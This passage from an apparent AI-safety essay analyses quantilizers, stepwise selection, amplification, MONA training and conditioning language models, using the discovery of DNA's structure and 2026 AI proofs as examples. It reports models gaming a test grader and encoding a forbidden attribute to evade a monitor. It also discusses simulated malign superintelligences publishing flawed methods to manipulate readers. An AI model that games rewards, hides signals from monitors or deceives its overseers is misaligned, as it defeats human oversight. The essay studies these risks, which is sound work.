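Neither baseline measures how likely a competent researcher would be to take a given step. A combination of keywords can be rare because it is brilliant or because it is useless, and citations partly measure attention. Shi and Evans also found that surprising advances came most often when scientists from one field solved a problem for an audience in a distant one. In those cases, the method may have been routine for the scientists who used it and surprising only to their readers. For example, a physics method that would be very improbable under a base distribution of biologists might not be if the distribution included physicists.

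### The structure of DNA

The discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 shows both kinds of step, because several able teams faced the same choices and some chose wrongly.

The first choice was to study DNA. Most biologists in the early 1940s expected genes to be made of protein, so Oswald Avery and two colleagues surprised them in 1944 with evidence that DNA could change the inherited traits of bacteria. After Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase's 1952 experiments on viruses, DNA was a reasonable choice.

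James Watson and Francis Crick, in Cambridge, then decided to build scale models of the molecule. That would not have surprised an expert either, because they were copying the method of Linus Pauling, the leading structural chemist of the day, who had used models in 1951 to find a helix that occurs in many proteins. It was also reasonable to expect a helix in DNA, since Maurice Wilkins's X-ray work in London already suggested one.

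The next choice was where to put the phosphates, the acidic groups that form part of each chain's backbone. Watson and Crick's first model, in late 1951, had three chains with the phosphates in the middle. Within days, Rosalind Franklin, who was taking X-ray pictures of DNA in London, saw that it could not hold as much water as she had measured. The head of Watson and Crick's laboratory then told them to leave DNA alone, and they did not build another model until early 1953. By then Pauling had made a similar mistake, proposing three chains with the phosphates inside. Franklin had correctly favoured the outside from early on. Experts therefore disagreed, and the right answer would have surprised some of them.

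Two harder steps remained. Crick saw a report of Franklin's measurements and realized from the crystal's symmetry that DNA had two chains running in opposite directions. Franklin had not drawn that conclusion. Crick happened to be studying a protein whose crystals had the same symmetry, so a step that would have surprised most specialists came fairly naturally to him.

The last step was to pair the bases, the four chemical units that carry the genetic message. Erwin Chargaff had reported in 1950 that DNA contains about as much adenine as thymine, and about as much guanine as cytosine, but had not inferred that the matching bases fit together. Watson first tried to pair each base with its own kind, using chemical forms from textbooks. The chemist Jerry Donohue, who shared his office, told him that the textbook forms were probably wrong. With the corrected shapes, Watson found the right pairs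 by moving cardboard cut-outs around on his desk.

We can put rough figures on these choices. The chances below are guesses about what an able specialist would have done in 1952 or early 1953:

| Choice | Chance of taking it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Work on DNA | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Build models | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| Expect a helix | 9 in 10 | 0.2 |
| Put the phosphates outside | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Run two chains in opposite directions | 1 in 8 | 3 |
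| Pair adenine with thymine, guanine with cytosine | 1 in 8 | 3 |

Together these come to about ten bits, or roughly one in 1,100 for a specialist who gets a single try at each. Making the last two steps each four times less likely would add four bits. But specialists got many tries, because a model with the wrong shape usually fails visibly. Crick later wrote that Franklin was only two steps from the solution. Those two steps are the hardest in the table. By late February 1953 she had independently concluded that the molecule had two chains. It seems very likely that somebody would have found the structure within a few years, as the critics argue. The most surprising steps depended on who happened to know what, and a base distribution drawn from only one of these laboratories would have lacked some of that knowledge.

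### A five-page counterexample

The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 allows a sharper test, since some of it went beyond anything human specialists had managed. One example is the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that transforms vectors in a regular way, such as a rotation or a stretch. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every operator maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting of quantum mechanics, where the problem is whether every bounded operator maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero subspace and the whole space.

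On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem in Hilbert space is no. Its model Claude had built an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. The problem's history suggests that this was surprising, because some of the people who knew the problem best had claimed the opposite. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that the answer is yes, and withdrew it after a gap came to light within days. Per Enflo, who had helped to show in the 1980s that the answer is no in the more general Banach spaces, claimed in 2023 that it is yes in Hilbert space.

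The path to the proof looks more ordinary. In October 2026 OpenAI released a result on hyperinvariant subspaces, which are mapped into themselves by every operator that commutes with the given one. An operator can have none of these and still have ordinary invariant subspaces, so this was an easier target. Claude read OpenAI's construction on 5 November, while already working on the problem, and had its own proof on 14 November. Both constructions combine finite-dimensional blocks. OpenAI kept the blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator, while Claude linked copies of the same block with small perturbations. The final operator is a limit of operators that extend nilpotent operators (those that send every vector to zero if applied enough times) on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces.

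This was a shock given the state of the field in September, but getting there from OpenAI's construction took nine days and a change to one part of that known design. Specialists could follow it quickly too. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026) confirmed the computer-checked version of the proof with three separate checkers. It also lists a self-contained explanation that the mathematician Cătălin Badea published within days.

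This is probably the clearest case for the critics among the year's results, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how many other changes Claude tried first. A large search, such as the one thousands of agents ran for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, can find a path that each of its agents would be very unlikely to take. An AI also produced OpenAI's construction, so the chain does not consist of steps that human mathematicians took.

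### Faster multiplication and Fourier transforms

The Fourier transform converts a list of N measurements, such as samples of a sound, into the strengths of the frequencies they contain. James Cooley and John Tukey published the standard fast method in 1965, and the number of operations it needs grows as N log N. Mathematicians also use the transform to multiply large numbers. To multiply 1234 by 5678, one can transform both lists of digits, multiply the results point by point, and transform back. This produces the column totals 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying the tens gives 7,006,652.

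In October 2026 OpenAI released algorithms that do both tasks in slightly fewer than n log n steps. David Harvey, who with Joris van der Hoeven had devised the previous best method for multiplication, called the new bound "utterly ridiculous" in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026). He wrote that most of OpenAI's other results had been "supposed to be true", whereas experts widely believed this one was false. The saving is far too small to notice in practice, since the first version lowered the exponent of log n by only 2⁻¹⁸². Harvey still considered it enormous by the standards of the field, where the advances of the previous fifty years had been much smaller.

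But the new algorithm builds directly on the one Harvey and van der Hoeven published in 2021. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) explains it step by step and shows that many of its parts were already standard. The algorithm starts with the usual method of multiplying by Fourier transforms. It chooses a transform length that is a product of different primes and arranges the numbers in a many-dimensional box whose side lengths are those primes, so that one long transform becomes several short ones. It then computes the short transforms with two known techniques, Rader's and Bluestein's algorithms.

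The new part is doing these short transforms at the same time instead of one after another. Simple two-number operations along k sides at once combine into a single k-dimensional Walsh transform, which applies the same operation along each side of a cube with 2ᵏ corners. The remaining task is to do huge batches of Walsh transforms slightly faster than usual.

The next step is less natural. A Walsh transform takes k steps, one per side, so two take 2k. The idea is to start one cube as if its first side were already done, then swap the contents of the two cubes partway through by adding and subtracting them. In principle, each cube then skips one step, for a total of 2k − 2. However, the cubes can only be added when they have reached the same stage, and getting them there takes two extra steps, so the method has saved nothing yet. A researcher who judged every step by the running time so far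 would probably have given up on it, even though it led to the final algorithm. In the terms of the 20-step example, wrong turns and right ones look the same for a while, and the search then depends on somebody continuing without signs of progress. AlphaGo's move 37 in 2016, which human players would rarely make, was similar because its value became clear only later.

In November OpenAI went much further, proving that the Fourier transform can be computed with about N times the square root of log N operations in a standard model that counts only weighted additions, and that no method can do substantially better. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the ideas behind both results. The fast method processes many inputs together with shifted signs, so that a fairly simple polynomial predicts almost every entry of the answer. The exceptions occur at positions known in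 advance, and the method corrects them separately. The proof that no much faster method exists uses a geometric measure of matrices from a companion paper on matrix multiplication.

Maier estimates that a transform of a million samples would need at most four or five times fewer operations, ignoring hidden constants, because a factor of about 20 shrinks to its square root, roughly 4.5. The theoretical change is larger, since Josh Alman and Kevin Rao had reduced only the leading constant for Walsh transforms in 2023, and results earlier in the autumn, some from online contributors, had removed only a tiny power of the logarithm. These earlier gains make the faster method look like the last step in a short chain. The other half of the result, an unrestricted lower bound, had less earlier progress to build on. Researchers had been trying to prove such a bound for any specific transform since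 the 1970s.

### Familiar methods or strange ones

Experts reacted differently to different 2026 proofs. The strongest remarks about strange methods concern another result from OpenAI's October release, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, called its central device a "completely new bizarre code" and "alien craziness" in messages published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She also suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. If so, there was more than one way to prove the theorem, and the improbability of the strange code overstates how hard the theorem was to reach.

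Anthropic's account of an earlier result on the Riemann hypothesis gives nearly the opposite picture. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of an important function all lie on one line, and mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Claude raised the figure to 67.2% by combining two recent lines of work with a paper from 2000. Anthropic says one of the main calculations would surprise no specialist. The step that mattered took what Anthropic calls "courage", because it meant treating together two parts of a space that behave in opposite ways. Anthropic has since proved a more general form of the hypothesis, but the earlier result is still a good example of mostly familiar steps combined with an unusual one.

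*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the broadest survey so far, covers 38 of the 372 groups of problems in OpenAI's October release. For each group, an AI reader identified the main devices in the proof, searched the literature for earlier versions, and graded each device as new, a new combination of known parts, or incremental. It graded the device in the Unique Games proof as new, in agreement with Moshkovitz, and gave the same grade to the device in a proof that no procedure can decide which polynomial equations have rational solutions. It graded the device for a case of the Hodge conjecture as a new combination, and placed several others between those two grades.

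The proofs repeatedly applied established methods in new settings. One, for example, applied a 1983 theorem about maps without fixed points to a question about infinite groups. This resembles Shi and Evans's finding about outsiders. Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of the largest in modern mathematics. The grades are provisional, and the selection favoured famous problems, which may have needed more new ideas than the rest. Still, the grades suggest that even very surprising theorems are often made mostly of familiar parts.

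How hard a proof is to read is a poor measure of how strange its steps are. After two weeks of hard work, Harvey had understood only a small fraction of the multiplication paper, while a Claude model could answer detailed questions about it within minutes. Harvey suggested that the problem might lie with human readers rather than the exposition. The steps could be likely under the distribution of the system that wrote them and still have a tiny probability under any distribution of human mathematicians. The guarantee for human-like behaviour does not cover such a system.

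The multiplication result also shows an easy way to supply some of the missing bits. If only one specialist in a thousand would spend a year trying to beat a bound that nearly everyone believes is optimal, choosing that goal takes about ten bits. A person can supply them by assigning the problem, as Qin and Simon did by providing the right two columns. The agent then has fewer unlikely choices to make, which helps as long as careful people given the same assignment would rarely cause harm while working on it.

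## Spreading the selection over many steps or rounds

An agent that needs 30 bits of selection does not have to apply them all at once. At each of ten steps, it could pick from the best eighth of what a careful person might do next, which takes only three bits at a time. This would also be much cheaper. Selecting a complete plan by brute force means generating and scoring about a billion plans, while ten steps with eight candidates each means scoring 80, provided that the proxy can score unfinished work. An agent that works for months has to choose in stages anyway, for the reasons Soares gave in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*

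### Multiplying the density ratios

At every step, a q-quantilizer takes an action with at most 1/q times the probability that the base distribution gives it after the same history. The world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. Multiplying over k steps, the agent produces any complete history with at most

(1/q)ᵏ

times its base probability. If a human's run of k steps causes a catastrophe with probability d, the agent's bound is d/qᵏ. For q = 1/8 and k = 10 the ratio is 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, exactly the same as for a single selection at q = 2⁻³⁰.

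The agent can reach this limit. Suppose that the highest-scoring action at each of ten steps has a base probability of 1/8. The agent takes it every time, so it always follows a path that a human would follow once in 1.07 billion runs. Longer runs are worse, since a hundred actions, each from the top 1%, allow a ratio of 10²⁰⁰, even though people do each of them fairly often. This is why MIRI warned about repeated games.

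### When harm adds up step by step

The result is much better if the total harm is a sum of separate harms, one for each step. Suppose that the next step's expected cost under the base distribution is at most c after every history the agent might reach. The single-step guarantee then limits the agent's expected cost for that step to c/q, whatever happened before. Adding up the steps gives

total expected cost ≤ k × c/q.

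For ten steps at q = 1/8, this bound is 80c. A human taking ten steps would incur up to 10c, so the agent's bound is only eight times the human's, even though the agent has applied 30 bits of selection. Taylor's original work included a case like this, a series of independent games whose costs add up.

Splitting the same 30 bits over more steps improves the bound further. The table assumes that the human's expected cost for the whole task stays the same and is spread evenly over the steps.

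| Steps | q at each step | Bound if harm adds up (human = 1) | General bound (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁻³⁰ | 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion |
| 2 | 2⁻¹⁵ | 32,768 | 1.07 billion |
| 3 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1,024 | 1.07 billion |
| 10 | 1/8 | 8 | 1.07 billion |
| 30 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.07 billion |

If each step of a ten-step task has a one in a million chance of catastrophe, the agent's overall chance of catastrophe is at most 0.008%. An agent that makes a single selection of the same strength, with d = 10⁻⁶, has no guarantee. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that the per-step chance holds after every history, which gives information about where harm can occur that p and d alone do not.

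### Harm in the combination

Those words are also hard to justify because selection leads the agent into histories that people rarely reach. After nine steps at q = 1/8, it may be in a situation that would arise in only one of 134 million human runs, and nobody has data on what happens when a careful person takes an ordinary tenth step from there.

A trading agent might buy an unremarkable amount of some metal each week. After nine purchases it owns most of the world's supply, and a tenth leaves manufacturers unable to buy what they need. If a human trader in that position would make the tenth purchase one time in eight, the base distribution's expected cost at that step is an eighth of a catastrophe. Since c must bound the expected cost even after the worst history, c = 1/8. The bound of 80c is then ten catastrophes, so it does not rule out a catastrophe.

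Many tasks probably lie between these extremes. Suppose that an ordinary first step has a one in a million chance of catastrophe, and that the chance doubles with each selected step. The ten-step bound is then about 0.8%, which is a hundred times worse than before but still useful. If the chance instead grows eightfold with each step, as fast as the selection itself, the bound is over 1,200 and stepwise selection gains nothing. Anyone proposing to spread out the selection therefore needs some reason to expect ordinary actions to stay fairly safe as the agent gets further from ordinary situations.

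### Counting visits to states

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy worked out how to quantilize in a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. She assigns the hidden harm to states instead of whole histories.

Let Z(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s, with later times counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the share for the trusted policy. If the trusted policy's average hidden harm is at most η, the agent's guaranteed value is

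average reward − η × (the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s) over all states).

The ratio thus applies to visits to states, not to complete histories. If many histories lead to the same few states, some histories can be a billion times as likely under the agent as under the trusted policy, even though the agent visits no state more than eight times as often. In the metal example, if careful traders corner the market on one day in 100,000, an agent with a maximum ratio of eight does so on at most eight days in 100,000. This works only if the state records how much metal the agent holds, so that a dangerous combination of purchases appears as a state.

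Kosoy also proved that a computer can find the best such policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not qualitatively harder than ordinary planning. But the method does not help when the goal is very improbable. If success is a state with p = 2⁻³⁰, an agent that succeeds half the time visits that state about 537 million times as often as the trusted policy does. All the hidden harm might be in that state, so the guarantee is as empty as it was for a single selection. Kosoy's result is useful for agents that do well by spending more time in good states that people already visit.

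Kosoy later considered an agent that quantilizes over one short stretch at a time, aiming to end each stretch in a situation that its user would then rate highly. In chess, the agent would keep reaching positions that the user likes but would need luck to reach alone. It would play much better than the user, though worse than an unrestricted chess program. A commenter objected that when people and a chess program agree on a move, people are often wrong about why it is good. In chess the resulting surprise is usually pleasant, but an agent with other aims could exploit such misjudgements.

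### Splitting questions among copies of a person

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed getting the extra ability from more human thinking instead of selection. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes a loop that starts with a person working with many copies of a simple AI agent, and the group is more capable than the person alone. Developers then train a faster agent to do what the group does, give the person many copies of that agent, and repeat. In the ideal version, everyone who receives a question can pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same. Researchers call this factored cognition.

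Such a system need not rank anything by a proxy, so q stays at 1. It depends on hard problems splitting into pieces that a person can handle, and on mistakes not spreading. If each person splits their question into five and the splitting goes ten levels deep, the tree contains about 12 million questions. At a rate of one disastrous mistake per million answers, we should expect about 12 such mistakes. Putting each question to three copies and taking the majority answer would cut the expected number to about 0.00004 if mistakes were independent, but copies of the same person tend to make the same mistakes.

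Training adds its own errors, and the general derivation applies to them too. Suppose a trained imitation is at most 10% more likely than the original to give any particular answer. Over a chain of 100 answers, it could still be nearly 14,000 times as likely as the original to produce some combinations (1.1¹⁰⁰).

Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a person would be as well aligned as that person, but denied that the same holds for an AI trained to win the person's approval. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he complained that Christiano's answers to one objection seemed to make other difficulties worse, and that he could see no consistent set of choices that would make the whole scheme work. For example, if the work is split into narrow questions that each get a minute of a person's thought, each person can do little harm, but a tree of such people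 may never develop a deep new idea.

Christiano replied that each round only has to preserve alignment, because the gap between the smartest aligned system available and the one in training is always small. A commenter guessed Yudkowsky would answer that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building one with an IQ of 200, but that even the first round needs a learning system powerful enough to develop dangerous aims of its own. Small gaps, like a q close to 1, keep the added risk of each round low if the previous round ended safely, but someone still has to show that it did.

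### Rewarding steps that look good in advance

Reinforcement learning adjusts an AI model to increase the reward it receives, and it normally credits each action with the rewards that follow later. An agent can therefore learn to prepare, early on, for a reward it doesn't deserve. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed to remove that credit. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on

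immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its actual results. The target is an undesired strategy that succeeds only when at least two steps work together, the kind of harm that the step-by-step guarantee fails to prevent.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests only for correctness, not for how much of the problem they covered. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the first model to begin as a bad programmer. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them. This earned high rewards, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With the new method, the model earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

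In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone. For two applicants with identical finances, it described the same thin margin between income and expenses more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The model with step-level approval scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

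The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers ran a fixed copy of the model on each summary and based the approval on its decision. The model in training soon learned to hide the nationality again, because doing so now earned approval immediately. Basing approval on a forecast can cause the same problem, even if the forecast is honest. If an overseer uses a prediction market, for example, traders who spot the hidden signal may bet on a high reward without telling anyone why.

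Farquhar and colleagues do not claim a bound like Taylor's. Within each step, the agent still looks for whatever scores highest, so nothing limits its density ratio, and it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about that step's value. They advise making each step too short to have an unacceptably dangerous effect, but admit that nobody knows how short that is for a strongly superhuman agent. An agent may also already have bad habits before this training begins.

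The method is more promising as a source of bits. People can often recognize a good idea they would not have had themselves. An overseer who reliably spots the best of eight proposed steps supplies three bits each time, or 30 over ten steps, without anyone rewarding the agent for the final outcome. Farquhar and colleagues expect that such agents can outperform imitation, and even people.

The agent gives up steps whose value nobody can foresee. AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach this way, and an overseer would approve the cube-swapping idea in OpenAI's multiplication algorithm only if they could already see where it led. The agent could explain its reasons beforehand, but this gives it more opportunity to persuade the overseer of something false. Christiano described the same dilemma in an interview, with the example of an AI that defends its design for a particle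 accelerator using physics that nobody can follow. People can either accept the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up much of what the AI could do.

### Retraining on selected outputs

Developers could also spread the selection over rounds of training. In each round, they keep the best eighth of the model's outputs and train the model to produce outputs like those. If the score stays the same, the top eighth of the top eighth is the top sixty-fourth, so after ten perfect rounds the model is a q-quantilizer of the original with q = 2⁻³⁰. This takes far less sampling than one equally hard selection, but the harm bound is the same. With d = 10⁻⁶, the bound reaches 26% after six rounds and exceeds 100% after seven, so it no longer constrains anything.

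We can't treat the retrained model as a new base distribution with the old d. Its harm probability may already be eight times higher after one round, and a real model, which generalizes from its training, may also produce harmful outputs that the original never would. Restoring the guarantee requires new evidence about the new model. For example, if inspectors removed seven-eighths of the harmful outputs in every round, the bound would stay at about one in a million. But inspectors can remove only the harm they recognize, and Taylor's guarantee did not depend on anyone recognizing harm.

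### Recursive quantilization

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, by the MIRI researcher Abram Demski, would let the AI improve its own base distribution and proxy. People supply a starting distribution over question-answering systems and a way to score them, and a quantilizer selects from that distribution. In the next round, one of the resulting systems proposes a safer or better distribution, another proposes a better way of scoring, and the quantilizer selects again. The rounds continue until another one would change nothing. Demski hopes that later systems will understand what people meant by their feedback better than any fixed score could.

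Demski then explains why quantilizers may be the wrong tool for this. Each round can multiply the chance of catastrophe by 1/q, so the bound weakens with every round until it guarantees nothing. This might be fixed if each round produced systems that were better at detecting catastrophes, which would lower the risk in the next. If the base risk started at one in a million and halved every round, the total risk over endless rounds at q = 1/8 would be at most 16 in a million. Demski could not find an argument that the risk would fall fast enough.

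A quantilizer also relies on random choices usually being harmless, but here one bad scoring rule can lead to the choice of a bad system, which then proposes the next scoring rule. For every system with the right values, there are many with wrong but equally coherent ones. If the wrong ones are a thousand times as common in the starting distribution, catastrophe is a thousand times as likely as success under that distribution, and no choice of q gives a useful bound. Most of the selection for the right values would have to be built into the starting distribution.

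A commenter suggested sampling only slight modifications of a system that people already trust, and continuing only if each new system at least halves the estimated risk of catastrophe. This relies on the assumption that small changes are rarely disastrous, which is more believable than the assumption that good systems are common. But a small change can make a system prefer a large change later, and the risk estimates come from earlier systems in the chain, so one bad estimate could make every later step unreliable. Another commenter preferred an agent that returns to a safe baseline in any situation not on an approved list, which people extend over time. This gives up on unlimited improvement but leaves people a chance to notice problems.

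In that discussion, Demski also objected to arguments that a step is "probably fine". If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being fine, the chance that all of them are fine is only 37%.

### Setting q from the proxy's known accuracy

All these schemes need a value for q, and in 2023 the AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen proposed deriving it from evidence about the proxy. Designers would test the proxy on ordinary human-like policies that they had not used to train it. If its average error on those policies is at most ε, then by the density-ratio argument its average error on the agent's choices is at most ε/q. The agent's guaranteed value is therefore its average proxy score minus ε/q, and the best q maximizes this. Taylor had already derived a version of this result, and Gillen extended it to an agent that is uncertain between many possible accounts of what people want.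 The best strategy then sometimes differs slightly from a quantilizer, because it leaves out the highest-scoring policies if their scores are too uncertain. In Gillen's small examples, the resulting q ranged from 0.63 to 0.02, or from less than one bit to nearly six.

This doesn't help when p is tiny. Let failure be worth 0 and success 1, and let q = p, so that a perfect proxy would make success certain. The guaranteed value is then 1 − ε/p, and for p = 2⁻³⁰ it is positive only if the average error is below about one in a billion. Machine learning rarely gets close to that. Gillen cites a program that reads handwritten digits, with an estimated true error of 1.8% and a proven upper bound of about 16%. A proxy with an average error of 1.8% on the scale from failure to success could support at most 5.8 bits of selection before the possible error covered the whole scale. If the designers could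 prove only 16%, the limit would be 2.6 bits. The method would therefore use a mild q, which is too weak to make the improbable outcome likely.

Gillen's treatment of long plans does not assume that each step's harm is independent. The designers fix one value of q for complete plans. The agent then draws its actions one at a time, giving each action the probability it has among the selected plans that begin with the actions already taken. The product of these probabilities is exactly the distribution over complete plans that the designers chose, so the total density ratio never exceeds 1/q. The agent must know how often each initial sequence of actions leads to a highly ranked plan. A commenter doubted that real plans could be divided so exactly, and Gillen hoped that sampling methods could correct an approximate division.

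Gillen expected the method to severely limit what an AI can do until people have much better ways to teach it their values, and worried that developers would be tempted to bypass the limit.

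## Conditioning a generative model to make excellent outputs likely

Most of these methods start from ordinary human behaviour and add selection. Another proposal is to change the base distribution so that excellent work is common, which would require much less selection. This looks easy with a language model, because developers could prompt it for the work of an outstanding researcher or for a paper from a later decade. If that works, premise 1 is false for the new distribution, even if it is true for an ordinary careful human.

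### What a condition buys

Let S be success and C the condition. Bayes' rule gives

P(S | C) = p × P(C | S) / P(C).

Conditioning on C can multiply the probability of success by at most 1/P(C). It reaches that limit when C holds in every successful case, so that P(C | S) = 1. A condition that holds in one case in a thousand can therefore raise the probability of success by at most a factor of a thousand, or about ten bits.

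Suppose that every success on the task with p = 2⁻³⁰ comes from an author with a rare ability, which about one author in a million (2⁻²⁰) has. A model restricted to such authors succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If it writes 1,024 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and a perfect test would find it. Conditioning then supplies 20 of the 30 bits, and sampling supplies the other 10. Without conditioning, it would take about a billion answers to reach the same chance of success.

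A condition does less to make excellent outputs likely when it is easy to claim falsely. In *Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022), a prompt introduces Alice, the world's best researcher on AI alignment, and the model continues with her answers to questions. But the text might come from a confused Alice who only thinks she is the best, or from a deceptive AI pretending to be her. Suppose that ten of a million researchers could solve the problem, and that a thousand of the million call themselves the world's best, including one of the ten. Restricting the model to the thousand raises the chance of drawing a solver from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The condition has about ten bits of improbability, but this hundredfold increase is only about 6.6 bits.

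Jermyn's remedy is to condition on evidence that a confused person could not supply. The prompt could include 132 theorems that Alice has proved, or report that she has solved 47 open problems and that proof checkers and well-regarded researchers have confirmed her solutions. The second prompt could describe a better mathematician than anyone alive, but it is also consistent with an Alice who has corrupted the checkers. Jermyn would therefore begin by asking her for some of the proofs and checking them independently.

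### What a condition does to the guarantee

Conditioning also changes the harm probability. Write H for the catastrophe. By the same rule,

P(H | C) = d × P(C | H) / P(C),

which can be as high as d/P(C). This is the bound that Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, applied to prompts and called very weak. Dividing the harm formula by the success formula gives

P(H | C) / P(S | C) = (d/p) × P(C | H) / P(C | S).

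The left side is the new value of d/p, the ratio that determines whether a quantilizer can have a useful guarantee. Conditioning on C lowers this ratio only if C is more common among successes than among catastrophes.

In the example, C holds in every success. With d = 10⁻⁶, the bound after the ten bits of sampling depends on how dangerous the rare authors are:

| Catastrophes among the rare authors | P(H given C) | Harm bound for the best of 1,024 |
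|---|---|---|
| As common as among ordinary authors | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |
| 100 times as common | 10⁻⁴ | 10% |
| As common as d and P(C) allow | 1 | none |

Someone who knows only d and P(C) has to assume the last row, where conditioning has gained nothing over 30 bits of selection. To do better, developers need evidence about the conditioned model itself, and the method's advantage is that they can sample from that model directly. For a 1% limit on catastrophe and even odds of success, the original task required about 160 billion harmless draws. The conditioned model has a success probability of 1 in 1,024, so it would need only about 150,000. But the inspectors have to recognize harm, and a subtle flaw in an otherwise brilliant design might not show for years.

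Conditioning on success itself gives the same distribution as a quantilizer with a perfect success test and q = p, so it achieves nothing new. A useful condition has to describe something else, such as an author or working environment that people have separate reasons to trust.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) gives a reason to expect conditioning to be fairly mild. A conditioned model ranks the cases that satisfy the condition by how likely they are, not by how well they satisfy it. If the condition is that somebody wants a lot of paperclips, the model would describe a trip to a shop, because that is how people usually get them. A quantilizer does the same within its top fraction. This keeps outputs mild only while ordinary ways of meeting the condition remain the most likely.

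### Predicting people who might exist

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version of the proposal. It treats a language model as a predictor of the text its data-collection process would collect. A prompt conditions the model on certain text having appeared, and the model continues with whatever would most likely accompany that text. The paper proposes using such a model to predict the most useful things that humans could write, and its main example is AI safety research.

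An early trial with GPT-3.5 shows the idea at a small scale. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model replied that there was no single solution, a fair prediction of what an article with that title would say. When the title presented the article as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote what at least looked like an attempt at a solution. The new title made a serious attempt more likely, but nobody could tell whether this attempt was the best the model could do.

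Hubinger and colleagues expect this approach to produce work at human level and slightly above it. There is no reason to expect a system trained only to imitate certain people to do better than those people. A predictor can go further because it can be conditioned on people who have never existed but plausibly could. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. They hope that the first transformative language models will fall below that level, and that people can use them to align the stronger models that follow.

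This limit is high enough to matter for premise 1. If 200 experts each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of making a discovery, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them made it within five years. Such a project is unusual but much more likely than one in a billion, so a predictor might produce the project's results under a fairly mild condition.

An earlier prompt by Jermyn describes a far longer project. Humanity bans research into more capable machine learning in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2% of its income on alignment. In the year 4000, researchers produce a textbook on how to align a superhuman AI, and people spend another century checking its proofs. The model has to write that textbook. Jermyn suggested generating several versions from slightly different histories and comparing them,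 in case two thousand years had not been enough.

### When an AI becomes the likelier author

The main danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe comes from the same Bayesian reasoning. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer. As AI improves, a request for outstanding work in any field increasingly becomes a request for AI work. GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and, at the end, attributed it to "an AI writer". Since OpenAI and Anthropic released their proofs in 2026, a request for the solution to a famous open problem in mathematics is also much more likely to make the model predict an AI author than it was when Hubinger and colleagues wrote.

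An AI author may be harmless, but in the worst case the model predicts the output of a malign superintelligence, which might publish an attractive but flawed alignment method to manipulate readers. This can happen even if no such system exists, as long as the model assigns some probability to its existence. A rough imitation could be dangerous even if the model itself is not superintelligent.

Let m be the probability that the model gives to a malign superintelligence already existing, and c the probability that the condition comes about by ordinary means. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the superintelligence could fake whatever people condition on. Its share of the conditioned distribution is then about

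m / (m + c).

| Model's probability m | Share after a 10-bit condition | Share after a 20-bit condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 51% |
| 1 in a thousand | 51% | 99.9% |

Once the condition is less likely than m, the malign author is the more likely explanation. If m is one in a million, developers can use a condition of at most about 13 bits while keeping the malign author's share of the probability below 1%. In the harm formula, P(C | H) is 1 for this catastrophe, so conditioning on better work never makes it rarer relative to success.

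The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a superintelligence that fakes a particular observation only one time in a thousand has a thousandth of the weight, which allows about ten more bits. However, m is the model's estimate, not the developers', and may be quite high by the time anyone has a model this good. Uncertainty about what other laboratories have built could be enough to raise it.

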